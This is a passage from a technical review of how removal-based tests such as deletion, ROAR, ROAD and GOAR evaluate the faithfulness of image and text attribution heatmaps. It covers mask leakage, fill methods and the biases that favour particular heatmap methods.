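| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ordinary deletion mostly ranked noisier versions of Grad-CAM higher, as expected from the argument about scatter, because noise breaks a compact map into isolated pixels. ROAR did no better, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to leaked information and possible problems in training. F-Fidelity was the only test with the right sign in every row, but its result for LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, was weak. Under LeRF, all four tests recovered the known order in all four rows, which supports using LeRF alongside MoRF when the damage is severe.

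F-Fidelity partly keeps ROAR's mismatch, since the heatmap explains one network and the test uses another. Fine-tuning with more missing pixels makes the fine-tuned copy more robust but lowers its agreement with the original network. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the default setting already reduced accuracy on intact images from 50.3% to 46.9%. Because the test removes random subsets of the top region, it also ignores how the heatmap ranks pixels within that region. However, it needs only one fine-tuning run. Comparing two heatmap methods on Tiny ImageNet took 4,026 seconds, while ROAR took 7,378 with a single removal setting, and the gap would grow with each additional method.

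The need for such repairs varies with the kind of data. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, zeroing 10% of the tokens lowered one text classifier's accuracy only from 82.5% to 79.8%, and ordinary deletion recovered the known order of heatmaps almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring accuracy at a few levels of random removal, and using ordinary deletion if accuracy hardly falls. A text model that does need preparation can learn to handle missing words during normal fine-tuning. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this with RoBERTa by masking tokens in the training texts, and found no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets.

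## What retraining gets wrong and how to correct it

Retraining makes damaged images familiar to a network, but it also lets the network learn from the damage. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right side of a picture, and a good heatmap marks the object. ROAR replaces the marked pixels with grey in every picture and trains a new network on the result. The grey hole is where the object was, so the new network can still classify almost every picture correctly. ROAR then gives the good heatmap a bad score because accuracy stays high.

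Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use this example to explain mask leakage, the class information that the shape or position of a removed area carries. Leakage can also help a bad heatmap under LeRF, where higher accuracy means a better score. A worthless heatmap could make the removal start at the top of the picture for one class and at the bottom for the other. The retrained network would then classify pictures by the position of the removed area, and the heatmap would get the best possible score.

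Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a related problem in methods that train one network to select pixels and another to classify the image from them. They prove that selecting a single pixel can encode the class. With handwritten digits, the selector could keep the first pixel for a 0, the second for a 1 and so on, and the other network could identify the digit from the pixel's position, ignoring its value. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of explanations that encode the class in this way.

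### Separating the pixels from the hole

Rong and colleagues analyse the leak with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about the class C is its entropy:

H(C) = −Σ_c p(c) · log2 p(c)

With two equally common classes, the entropy is 1 bit. The mutual information between an image x and the class is

I(x;C) = H(C) − H(C|x)

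where H(C|x) is the average uncertainty that remains once the image is known.

Mutual information limits how accurate a classifier can be. For two equally common classes, the best possible classifier is right 50% of the time at 0 bits, between 75% and 89% of the time at 0.5 bits, and 100% of the time at 1 bit. The accuracy of a retrained network is therefore a rough substitute for the mutual information, which would take too much computation to calculate for whole images.

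Write M for the mask and x' for the image after the experimenter has filled the hole. One can add up the information that M and x' together carry about the class in either order:

I(C;M) + I(C;x'|M) = I(C;x') + I(C;M|x')

Rearranging this gives the identity behind the analysis:

I(C;x') = I(C;x'|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x')

- I(C;x') is the evaluation outcome, everything that the filled image reveals about the class and that a retrained network can use.
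- I(C;x'|M) is the feature information, what the filled image adds for someone who already knows the mask.
- I(C;M) is the mask information, what the hole reveals by its shape and position alone.
- I(C;M|x') is the mitigator, what the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image.

A constant fill makes the mitigator almost zero. Anyone can find the grey pixels in the filled image and reconstruct the mask from them, so the mask itself adds nothing, and the mask information counts in full. If the fill hides the hole, the mask would still be news to someone who has only the filled image. The mitigator is then large and cancels the mask information. In the left-or-right example, the values in bits are:

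| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| One that hides the hole completely | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

An ideal fill would therefore make x' and M share almost no information. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that the shared information can't be exactly zero when both reveal the class. Suppose a bad heatmap marks an empty corner on the object's side and leaves the object in view. The feature information is zero because the mask already reveals the class, even though the object is visible. But with a fill that hides the hole, the outcome is still 1 bit, so accuracy stays high and the heatmap correctly gets a bad score. In such cases, the outcome under a good fill is a better guide to the heatmap's quality than the feature information that the analysis sets out to estimate.

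### How much the holes reveal

To measure the leak on real images, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 84.5% accuracy. They made heatmaps with integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, using each method alone and with SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad or VarGrad.

They then trained another ResNet-18 on the masks alone. For integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, only a few points below the network that had the full images. A small three-layer network could also identify almost without error the pixels that the experimenters had replaced with the mean colour. The mask information was therefore high and the mitigator close to zero, which are the two conditions for a strong leak.

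### Filling a hole from its neighbours

Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x = 1/6 · (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1, and the direct neighbours count twice as much as the diagonal ones. Some neighbours may be missing too, so a program has to solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. This is fast even for many pixels, because each equation involves at most nine of them. The program then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't detect the fill by checking whether a pixel is the exact average of its neighbours.

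Take a vertical edge between a dark area with a brightness of 0.2 and a bright area of 0.8. The experimenter removes two pixels that touch across the edge, p on the dark side and q on the bright side. The equations are

p = (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + q)/6 + (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8)/12

q = (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + p)/6 + (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8)/12

and the solution is p = 0.37 and q = 0.63. The fill blurs the edge but doesn't break it, whereas a dataset mean of 0.45 would leave two identical pixels that match neither side. It also shows the drawback, which is that the fill puts back part of what the experimenter meant to remove. In an area of even colour, a missing pixel gets its original value back, apart from the noise.

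The small network made far more errors when finding pixels filled this way, though it would have made even more with a perfect fill. A generative network hid the missing pixels best, but it added new patterns to a dog and produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend the linear fill.

Other researchers avoid the leak without hiding the hole. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune on random masks, whose positions carry no class information. On boiler sensor readings, their LeRF scores correlated at 0.86 with the known order of the heatmaps, compared with 0.36 for ROAR, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the leak from that of other differences. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) describes a test on images that an experimenter has altered ("poisoned"). The experimenter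 replaces the pixels marked by the heatmap with those of the clean original, so a correct heatmap restores a real image and leaves no hole, but this works only if the experimenter planted the evidence.

### What the new fill changes

With the linear fill, Rong and colleagues found that rankings with and without retraining mostly agreed. They therefore propose leaving out the retraining and call the result ROAD, short for "remove and debias". The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they removed the top pixels according to integrated gradients with SmoothGrad:

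| Pixels removed | Mean fill, retrained | Linear fill, retrained | Mean fill, original network | Linear fill, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9 | 69.7 | 44.1 | 67.7 |
| 30% | 75.6 | 67.3 | 22.0 | 54.1 |
| 50% | 75.0 | 67.5 | 14.7 | 45.6 |
| 90% | 65.2 | 60.4 | 10.9 | 24.6 |

With the mean fill and retraining, removing half of the pixels lowered accuracy no more than removing a tenth, as one would expect if the networks were using the pattern of removed pixels to predict the class. The linear fill lowered retrained accuracy by up to eight points, even though it restores some of the removed content.

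To compare rankings, they computed the rank correlation between the orders that different versions of the test gave the eight heatmap methods. They repeated the experiment on Food101 with a ResNet-50:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, linear | Food101, mean | Food101, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
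| With and without retraining, both MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, both LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for ROAD, because the agreement is high on both datasets. However, the agreement is only in how the methods rank. In the example above, with half of the pixels missing, accuracy was 67.5% with retraining and 45.6% without, so the linear fill doesn't make the images fully familiar to the model.

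The agreement between MoRF and LeRF is less convincing. On Food101, the two ROAD rankings were unrelated, and the rankings from the mean fill agreed better. Rong and colleagues note that the Food101 curves are very close together, so small differences can change the ranking. They also argue that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since the two removal orders can test different strengths.

They suggest that leakage may cause a major share of the disagreement on CIFAR-10, but some of their results don't fit this explanation. Agreement also rose without retraining, when the network had no chance to learn from the holes. There, the rise is more likely because the linear fill looks less unfamiliar to the network. The generative fill hid the holes best, yet the agreement between MoRF and LeRF was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. Hiding the holes was evidently not enough to make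 MoRF and LeRF agree, perhaps because of the patterns the fill invented.

Testing one heatmap method on one graphics processor took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD, about 99% less. Almost all of the difference comes from leaving out the retraining. Ordinary removal with the mean fill, the test that ROAD improves on, was faster still, at 18 seconds.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) tested ROAD independently on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks. It used the gap between the LeRF and MoRF scores, averaged over removal of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. ROAD gave low scores to random and nearly constant heatmaps. Average Drop, a score based on multiplying the image by its heatmap, rated one of the nearly constant heatmaps about as highly as real ones.

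They also trained networks to recognise small geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds unrelated to the class, so the shape could reasonably serve as the correct answer for a heatmap. ROAD tracked the known quality of the heatmaps much better than Average Drop did, both on these images and on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures. Domeniconi and colleagues note that ROAD, like other removal tests, depends only on the order of the pixels, so it can't distinguish a sharp heatmap from a washed-out one that ranks the pixels the same way.

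### Why a blurrier heatmap can score better

Hiding the removed region doesn't remove every effect of its shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2026, first posted in 2023), Song, Cha and Seo show that blurring a heatmap often improves its score in both ROAR and ROAD.

Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Write Z for the network and the heatmap method, A for the heatmap and Ã for a processed version of it, such as a blurred one. If the processing uses only A, and perhaps some independent random numbers, then for a given image X

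I(Z;Ã|X) ≤ I(Z;A|X)

Processing the heatmap can't add information about the network, so any improvement in its score must have another cause.

The inequality doesn't rule out such an improvement, and Song and colleagues construct a case with two pixels. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the class is the value of the first. Depending on Z, the heatmap ranks the first pixel higher half of the time and the second pixel higher the other half. When the experimenter removes the top-ranked pixel, the first pixel remains in half of the cases, so a retrained classifier can be right 75% of the time. If the experimenter replaces every heatmap with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, the heatmap contains no information about Z, but accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible score. The case is contrived, since the fixed heatmap happens to pick the right pixel, but it proves that the score can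 improve when the heatmap contains less information.

Random masks show the same effect on photographs. Song and colleagues ran ROAR on CUB-200, a collection of bird pictures, and removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle:

| Removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

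Neither mask depends on the network, yet at 50% removal the rectangle lowers accuracy by over 40 points more than the scattered pixels do. A retrained network can infer isolated missing pixels from their neighbours, but a solid hole removes a whole area. Noisy linear imputation also infers missing pixels from their neighbours, but does so before the image reaches the network. The bias therefore favours solid regions, whereas ordinary pixel-flipping with flat fills favours scattered pixels.

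For the main test, they processed real heatmaps in two ways. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel blurred them, and a maximum filter replaced each value with the largest in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. They used CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), nine heatmaps or baselines and three levels of removal, which gives 81 comparisons per filter. The table counts how often the processed heatmap led to lower accuracy, and so to a better score:

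| Test | Maximum filter | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The counts don't show how large the improvements were, and some were small. The comparisons also share images and networks, so they aren't independent. But the direction is consistent, and Grad-CAM, the main exception, fits the explanation because its maps are already coarse and the filters hardly change them.

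Song and colleagues also compared unprocessed heatmaps by the total variation of their masks, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. In a row of ten pixels with five removed, a mask that removes every other pixel has nine changes, while one that removes the first five has one. In ROAR, a straight line relating total variation to retrained accuracy accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences between methods, depending on the dataset and the level of removal. This correlation alone wouldn't show that a mask's shape affects the score, because methods with compact masks might also be more faithful, but the results with filters and random rectangles make a causal effect much more likely.

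The argument doesn't show that a blurred heatmap is a worse explanation. Blurring can average out noise and bring the ranking closer to what the network used, even though it discards information. Conversely, an encrypted heatmap would keep all the information but be useless as a ranking. A better score after blurring could therefore come from a better ranking, a more favourable shape, or both, and ROAR can't separate these causes.

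Song and colleagues recommend reporting the total variation of the masks alongside ROAR or ROAD scores, and not ranking methods by these scores alone. Their evidence comes from images, and they expect that the bias may take other forms in text or graphs.

### Subtracting the heatmap from the image

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing whole pixels. Suppose two images of different classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. One heatmap gives these pixels the values 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. Accuracy falls only when both pixels are removed, so ROAR gives the two heatmaps the same score, although only the first matches the difference between the images. ROAD has the same limitation.

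They also point out that the result depends on the coordinates. If one described the same two images with a single number measuring the combined difference, removing that number would be enough. They concede that this matters less if a heatmap is meant to rank pixels.

GOAR treats the heatmap as a direction in which to move the image:

1. Compute the heatmap v for each image x.
2. Subtract it from the image at a chosen strength.
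3. Add a little noise and have a diffusion model remove it, which brings the result closer to a realistic image.
4. Train a new network on the moved images and record which ones it misclassifies.
5. Repeat at greater strengths and count the images misclassified so far.

The count is cumulative because moving the classes too far makes them distinguishable again. If one class sits at +1 and the other at −1, moving each by 1 toward the other puts both at 0, where no network can separate them. Moving each by 2 swaps them, and a retrained network separates them perfectly. But a cumulative count also includes chance errors. A network that misclassifies a random 10% of images at each of five strengths would reach 41%, so the score needs to be compared with that of random vectors, as Park and colleagues do.

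The diffusion step is meant to prevent leakage. Without it, the retrained networks learned to recognise traces of the subtracted heatmaps, and every real method scored worse than random vectors.

Park and colleagues made artificial data with 64 features, whose averages were +1 in one class and −1 in the other. They mixed the correct direction with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR's score got worse as the noise increased, while ROAR's and ROAD's scores stayed the same. All 64 features are equally informative here, so no order of removal is better than another, and a test of rankings should give a tie. Park and colleagues nevertheless count the tie as a failure of the pixel tests. The experiment shows that GOAR measures how well the heatmap matches the direction between the classes, rather than the quality of its ranking.

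Their tests on tables of data are stronger evidence against ROAR. They used simple models whose true feature weights are known and measured how well each test's scores agreed with the overlap between the heatmap's top features and the true ones. A correlation of 1 is best:

| Dataset | GOAR | ROAR | Eval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| Heloc | 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| Synthetic | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

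Eval-X, from Jethani and colleagues, replaces ROAR's repeated retraining with one network trained with half of the features masked at random. GOAR did not score best on every measure; on the Adult dataset, its correlation with agreement about the signs of the top features was 0.15, compared with 0.75 for Eval-X.

Besides retraining, GOAR needs a diffusion model for each kind of data. Processing the CIFAR-10 dataset took three to four minutes on one graphics processor. The usual objection to ROAR also applies to GOAR, because both test retrained networks.

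### Keeping the top pixels and fine-tuning

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the pixels with negative relevance that ROAR leaves in the image can keep accuracy high because they often lie on the object.

A retrained network can learn to classify images using pixels that a correct heatmap marks as negative. Suppose a patch of fur adds 1 to the logit for "dog" and 3 to the logit for "wolf". Without the fur, the logits are 3 and 0, and the probability of "dog" is 0.95. With the fur, they are 4 and 3, and the probability is 0.73. A faithful heatmap for the probability of "dog" therefore gives the fur a negative value, although fur is evidence of a dog. Once the dog's face has been removed, a retrained network can learn to recognise dogs by the remaining fur.

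Sorting by magnitude removes the fur too, but features that the original network ignored can still keep accuracy high. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels, remove the rest and measure how much accuracy remains. They fine-tune only the final classification layer of the explained network, with 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The other layers stay unchanged, so the test stays closer to the explained network than ROAR does.

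Keeping pixels doesn't stop mask leakage, as the heatmap that marks the top or the bottom of the picture shows. Freezing most of the network probably makes the holes harder to exploit, since only the last layer can adapt to them. A fill that hides the mask would help further, but Cai and colleagues object to changing the fill. Many heatmaps measure a pixel's contribution relative to a particular baseline, so a heatmap computed against black measures something different from a test that fills the holes from neighbouring pixels. Using the heatmap's own constant baseline as the fill avoids that mismatch but leaves the mask visible.

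## Which heatmap methods the test favours

Cai and colleagues object to tests that fill removed pixels with values different from the heatmap's own baseline. But if a heatmap method and the test remove pixels in the same way, they may share the same errors, and a good score may only show that they agree. Other methods can raise their scores by finding pixels whose removal acts like an adversarial attack, or by being trained on the score itself.

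### Heatmaps made by removing pixels

Occlusion, RISE and methods that estimate Shapley values all hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Pixel-flipping does much the same, so some agreement between these methods and the test is legitimate. If hiding a dog's face lowers the score for "dog", a heatmap that marks the face gives correct information about the network.

When an occlusion heatmap and a deletion test use the same fill, their agreement is circular if it comes from a side effect of that fill. Suppose a network responds to grey squares on grass as it would to a fence, which lowers its score for "dog". An occlusion heatmap made with grey squares then marks the grass as relevant, and a deletion test with grey squares supports that result. Neither would happen with a fill that looks like grass.

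The test is fully circular for occlusion when it removes one feature at a time. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) discusses a test that correlates each word's relevance with the drop from removing that word alone. Occlusion defines relevance as that same drop, so it gets a perfect correlation on any network. The same would happen in the single deletion test of Hesse and colleagues if the occlusion heatmap used the test's own network, patches and fill.

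Cumulative removal breaks this identity. Zhou and Shah compared five methods on film reviews with an average length of 19 words, using a RoBERTa classifier. They deleted words outright, both in the occlusion method and in the tests:

| Method | Correlation with single removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.527 | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.369 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.369 | 0.525 |
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 0.509 |
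| Gradient sensitivity | 0.162 | 0.327 |
| Random | 0.004 | 0.218 |

Occlusion has a lower AOPC than integrated gradients, which deletes no words. LIME and SHAP, which remove many combinations of words, do best. Sliding-window occlusion also did poorly on images, coming last of the four methods that Petsiuk and colleagues compared.

A small example shows how occlusion can fail a test that removes regions in the same way. Suppose a picture's score is 0.4 for region A plus 0.6 if regions B and C are both visible:

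| Method | A | B | C | Removal order | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | B, C, A | 0.55 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A, B, C | 0.60 |
| Best possible order | – | – | – | B, A, C | 0.65 |

Removing B destroys everything that B and C contribute together, so removing C next has no further effect. Occlusion's order has the lowest AOPC of the six possible orders.

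*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) shows that sorting by Shapley value maximises the insertion AUC for additive models, loglinear models and naive Bayes, but not necessarily for other models. It adds that this mismatch doesn't make either the Shapley values or the AUC wrong.

Using the same fill as the test can still help a heatmap method. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) argues on intuitive grounds that Shapley methods should score better when the test treats missing inputs as they do. In the final comparison by Blücher and colleagues, Shapley values lost more than half of their lead over LRP when computed with mean fill instead of the test's own fill. Mean fill also disturbs the network more, so some of that loss may come from worse heatmaps rather than from the mismatch in fill.

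*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) compares RISE with a variant called RISE+ under ordinary deletion and under a matching variant, Deletion+. Lower scores are better in both tests. On a ResNet-50, RISE+ lowered the score from 0.411 to 0.354 under ordinary deletion and from 0.256 to 0.192 under Deletion+. These are improvements of 0.057 and 0.064, so RISE+ gained only slightly more under the matching test. The percentage improvements differ more, at 14% and 25%, mostly because the starting score was lower under Deletion+.

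The circularity objection is therefore strong for single removals and weaker for cumulative ones. If a removal-based method still outperforms the others when the test uses a different fill and different regions, the procedure it shares with the test can't be the main reason.

### Gradient maps and early drops

A network's output can depend slightly on thousands of pixels. Suppose overwriting any pixel of a 224 by 224 image raises or lowers the logit by 0.002, with random signs. Overwriting a random tenth of the pixels, about 5,018, typically changes the logit by only about 0.14, because the effects mostly cancel. Overwriting as many pixels that all lower the logit reduces it by about 10, although the object may still be clearly visible.

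Signed gradient methods can find such pixels. Gradient times input estimates how much the score would fall if each pixel were set to zero, so its top pixels are close to the most damaging choice for a test that replaces pixels with zeros. An adversarial attack similarly searches for a small change that lowers the score as much as possible. Gradient sensitivity discards the sign, so it should benefit less.

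In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues used pixel-flipping to compare integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They used patches of 32 by 32 pixels for occlusion and 25 gradient evaluations per image for integrated gradients. In the test, they filled removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts.

All three methods did much better than a random order. With integrated gradients, the class score fell by far the fastest at first but then levelled off, while the occlusion and LRP orders steadily removed the evidence for the class until none was left. In the review's example, a picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog lost most of its score after 10% of its pixels were flipped in the integrated gradients order, but it still looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients had in effect produced an adversarial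 example.

The inpainting supports this interpretation because it restores a scattered pixel to nearly its original value, so hard edges are an unlikely cause of the fast drop. But the interpretation is based on the shape of the curves and one example picture, and the review doesn't measure how often this happens.

The early drop with integrated gradients shows that the network's output does depend on those pixels, which is useful to know when studying how fragile the network is. But the pixels don't explain well why the network recognised a dog, because almost all of the dog is still there after they are removed. AOPC gives the most weight to early drops, so a heatmap like this can score well even if its curve later stalls.

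Removing patches instead of single pixels weakens the effect, because pixels with opposite signs cancel within each patch. In the example above, overwriting the most damaging tenth of the 9 by 9 patches lowers the logit by about 2 instead of 10.

Another possible remedy is to change the heatmap. Training determines how the network's output varies between realistic images but leaves it largely unconstrained in other directions, which adds noise to the gradient. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) keep only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which similar training images differ. The resulting heatmaps tend to be less noisy, and they are harder to change by manipulating the network.

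### Heatmaps optimised for the score

Some methods optimise the test score directly. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes searches for the features that give the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Zhou and Shah used a beam search, which reached an AOPC of 0.740 on the film reviews, compared with 0.682 for LIME, and took slightly less time. Edin and colleagues later used a beam search to find the limits of AOPC.

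*Learn to Rank* trains a network to produce heatmaps with good deletion and insertion scores. Ordinary training can't do this, because the scores depend only on the order of the regions. A tiny change in a heatmap usually leaves that order, and therefore the scores, unchanged, so the training algorithm has no information about which changes would help. The paper's method, AHA, replaces sorting with a smooth approximation in which a region can be, for example, 70% inside the top ten. The training algorithm can then adjust the heatmaps gradually.

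According to the paper, optimising single pixels would encourage the adversarial behaviour described above. AHA therefore ranks squares during training, on randomly shifted grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28. It also penalises isolated peaks in the heatmap.

The table gives results for the predicted class on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over black, mean and blurred fills. "Refined" means AHA was optimised for three more steps on the image being explained. TIS makes heatmaps for transformers by removing subsets of tokens.

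| Network | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA, refined | 0.122 | 0.649 |
| ViT-B/16 | TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 |
| ViT-B/32 | AHA | 0.147 | 0.565 |
| ViT-B/32 | AHA, refined | 0.126 | 0.608 |
| ViT-B/32 | TIS | 0.170 | 0.609 |
| ConvNeXt Small | AHA | 0.174 | 0.591 |
| ConvNeXt Small | AHA, refined | 0.158 | 0.608 |
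| ConvNeXt Small | Grad-CAM | 0.275 | 0.627 |

The refined version was trained on both deletion and insertion. It has the best deletion score on all three networks, but Grad-CAM has a better insertion score than AHA on ConvNeXt, and TIS has a slightly better one on ViT-B/32.

How much a method gains from optimising the test scores also depends on how closely the test matches the version it optimises for. MDA, an earlier method, optimises the scores separately for each image. On ViT-B/16 in the setup above, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.456, below TIS's 0.496. Under the procedure MDA's developers use, with different fills and a selection of 5,000 images, MDA led TIS by 0.624 to 0.565.

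AHA's lead over TIS shrank when the test changed. On those 5,000 images, AHA scored 0.716 to TIS's 0.565 on insertion minus deletion, but only 0.555 to 0.543 on the gap between ROAD's LeRF and MoRF scores. The two scales differ, so the leads can't be compared exactly. AHA still came first on ROAD, which it had not trained on, and this suggests that what it learned was not specific to one score.

A more basic problem with AHA, a trained heatmap network, is that without refinement it computes the heatmap from the image and the class alone, without using the classifier. In one experiment, the researchers retrained a classifier on ImageNet with a white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses. The classifier learned to use the circle, but AHA, trained on the original classifier, kept marking the usual features. Only the refinement steps moved the heatmap towards the circle. A developer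 can therefore learn little from AHA's average score about a classifier that has changed since AHA was trained.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves a greedy search that divides an image into 64 superpixels and adds the most useful one at each step. Such a search can miss superpixels that are useful only in combination. The paper's method, TRACE, first samples whole sets of superpixels, keeps the best sets and samples more like them. The greedy search then continues from the best set found.

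On correctly classified ImageNet pictures, TRACE raised the insertion score for CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.843 to 0.868. (CLIP networks learn from images paired with captions.) For two other networks, it improved insertion but made deletion worse:

| Network | Insertion, greedy | Insertion, TRACE | Deletion, greedy | Deletion, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN101 | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.046 | 0.072 |
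| ResNet-101 | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.130 | 0.142 |

TRACE looks for superpixels that are enough on their own, which insertion measures. On both networks, the deletion score worsened by more than the insertion score improved. CoPAIR, another starting procedure from the same paper, raised the insertion score further on CLIP RN101, to 0.704.

When a method has optimised a removal score, the score still measures how the output responds to removal, but it is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. The method could have improved it by exploiting the values that replace removed pixels or the network's weaknesses. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show for text that removal-based scores can rise dramatically without better explanations.

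Zhou and Shah argue, by contrast, that researchers who accept a score as the measure of quality should use the explanation with the best score. To check for overfitting, they gave reviews random labels, planted words or sentences that revealed the label, and trained classifiers on these reviews. They then measured what share of the planted words each method ranked at the top. When they planted a sentence in only one class, beam search did best, with 0.92 against 0.84 for LIME. When they planted sentences in both classes, it scored 0.67, below the 0.72 for LIME and occlusion.

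These results count against severe overfitting, but they show that the heatmap with the best score isn't always the best at finding known evidence. The reviews were also short, whereas a photograph has thousands of pixels for an optimiser to exploit. It is safest to treat an optimised score as an estimate of the best attainable score, as Edin and colleagues do.

### Whether the test favours LRP

The researchers who developed LRP also developed pixel-flipping and region perturbation, and LRP performed best in their 2015 comparison. In that paper, Samek and colleagues responded to the suspicion that the test favours LRP by arguing that the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, whereas LRP keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer.

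This reply is correct but incomplete. Doubling every value in an LRP heatmap would break the conservation rule without changing the test score. But the choice of patches, fill and stopping point could still favour some methods. The comparison also left out occlusion and integrated gradients, which did well in later tests.

They also argue that their setup "slightly disfavours LRP". LRP was designed for two-class classifiers, where an output of zero means maximal uncertainty. A network with many classes only has to give the correct class the highest score, so its point of maximal uncertainty may be a positive number. LRP then distributes too much relevance. For example, if the output is 12 and the point of maximal uncertainty is 5, LRP distributes 12 although only 7 is evidence for the class.

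However, a starting value that is too high can't by itself change the ranking. Both LRP rules in the paper pass relevance down in fixed proportions, so starting from 7 instead of 12 multiplies every pixel's value by 7/12 without changing their order. A network trained with a different objective might yield better LRP heatmaps, but Samek and colleagues chose not to retrain the networks.

Later comparisons support part of the 2015 result. LRP ranked above gradient sensitivity in all four of Blücher and colleagues' setups shown earlier, even though the setups used different fills and removal orders. LRP's rank relative to other methods varies more. Integrated gradients beat it in two of those setups, and Shapley values beat it in Blücher and colleagues' final comparison. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, gradient times input, which is equivalent to one version of LRP on their network, came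 first under MoRF with mean fill and last under LeRF.

The results also depend on the network. In the 2020 review, LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which Samek and colleagues attribute to VGG-16's standard pooling layers. Four of the review's five authors also co-wrote the 2015 comparison, and they describe the review as "a slightly biased point of view". The evidence supports LRP over plain gradient sensitivity but doesn't show that LRP is the best method in general.

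### What the order leaves out

Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the regions. Zhou and Shah call such tests value-agnostic, because any two heatmaps with the same ranking get the same score. In the four-region example from earlier sections, the two heatmaps below both remove A, B, C and then D, so both get the best possible AOPC of 0.50:

| Heatmap | A | B | C | D | AOPC | Correlation for pairs |
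|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first heatmap shows that A matters twice as much as B and eight times as much as C. The second shows A, B and C as almost equally important, which would mislead anyone who reads the colours as amounts.

The last column comes from a test called sensitivity-n. The experimenter removes many sets of n regions and, for each set, compares the drop in the target score with the sum of the heatmap's values for those regions. Ideally, the two are equal for every set, but experimenters usually report the correlation between them.

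Here n is 2, so there are six pairs. Removing A and D lowers the score by 0.45, while removing B and C lowers it by 0.28. The first heatmap ranks these two pairs in the correct order, with sums of 0.42 and 0.25, but the second reverses them, with sums of 0.35 and 0.65.

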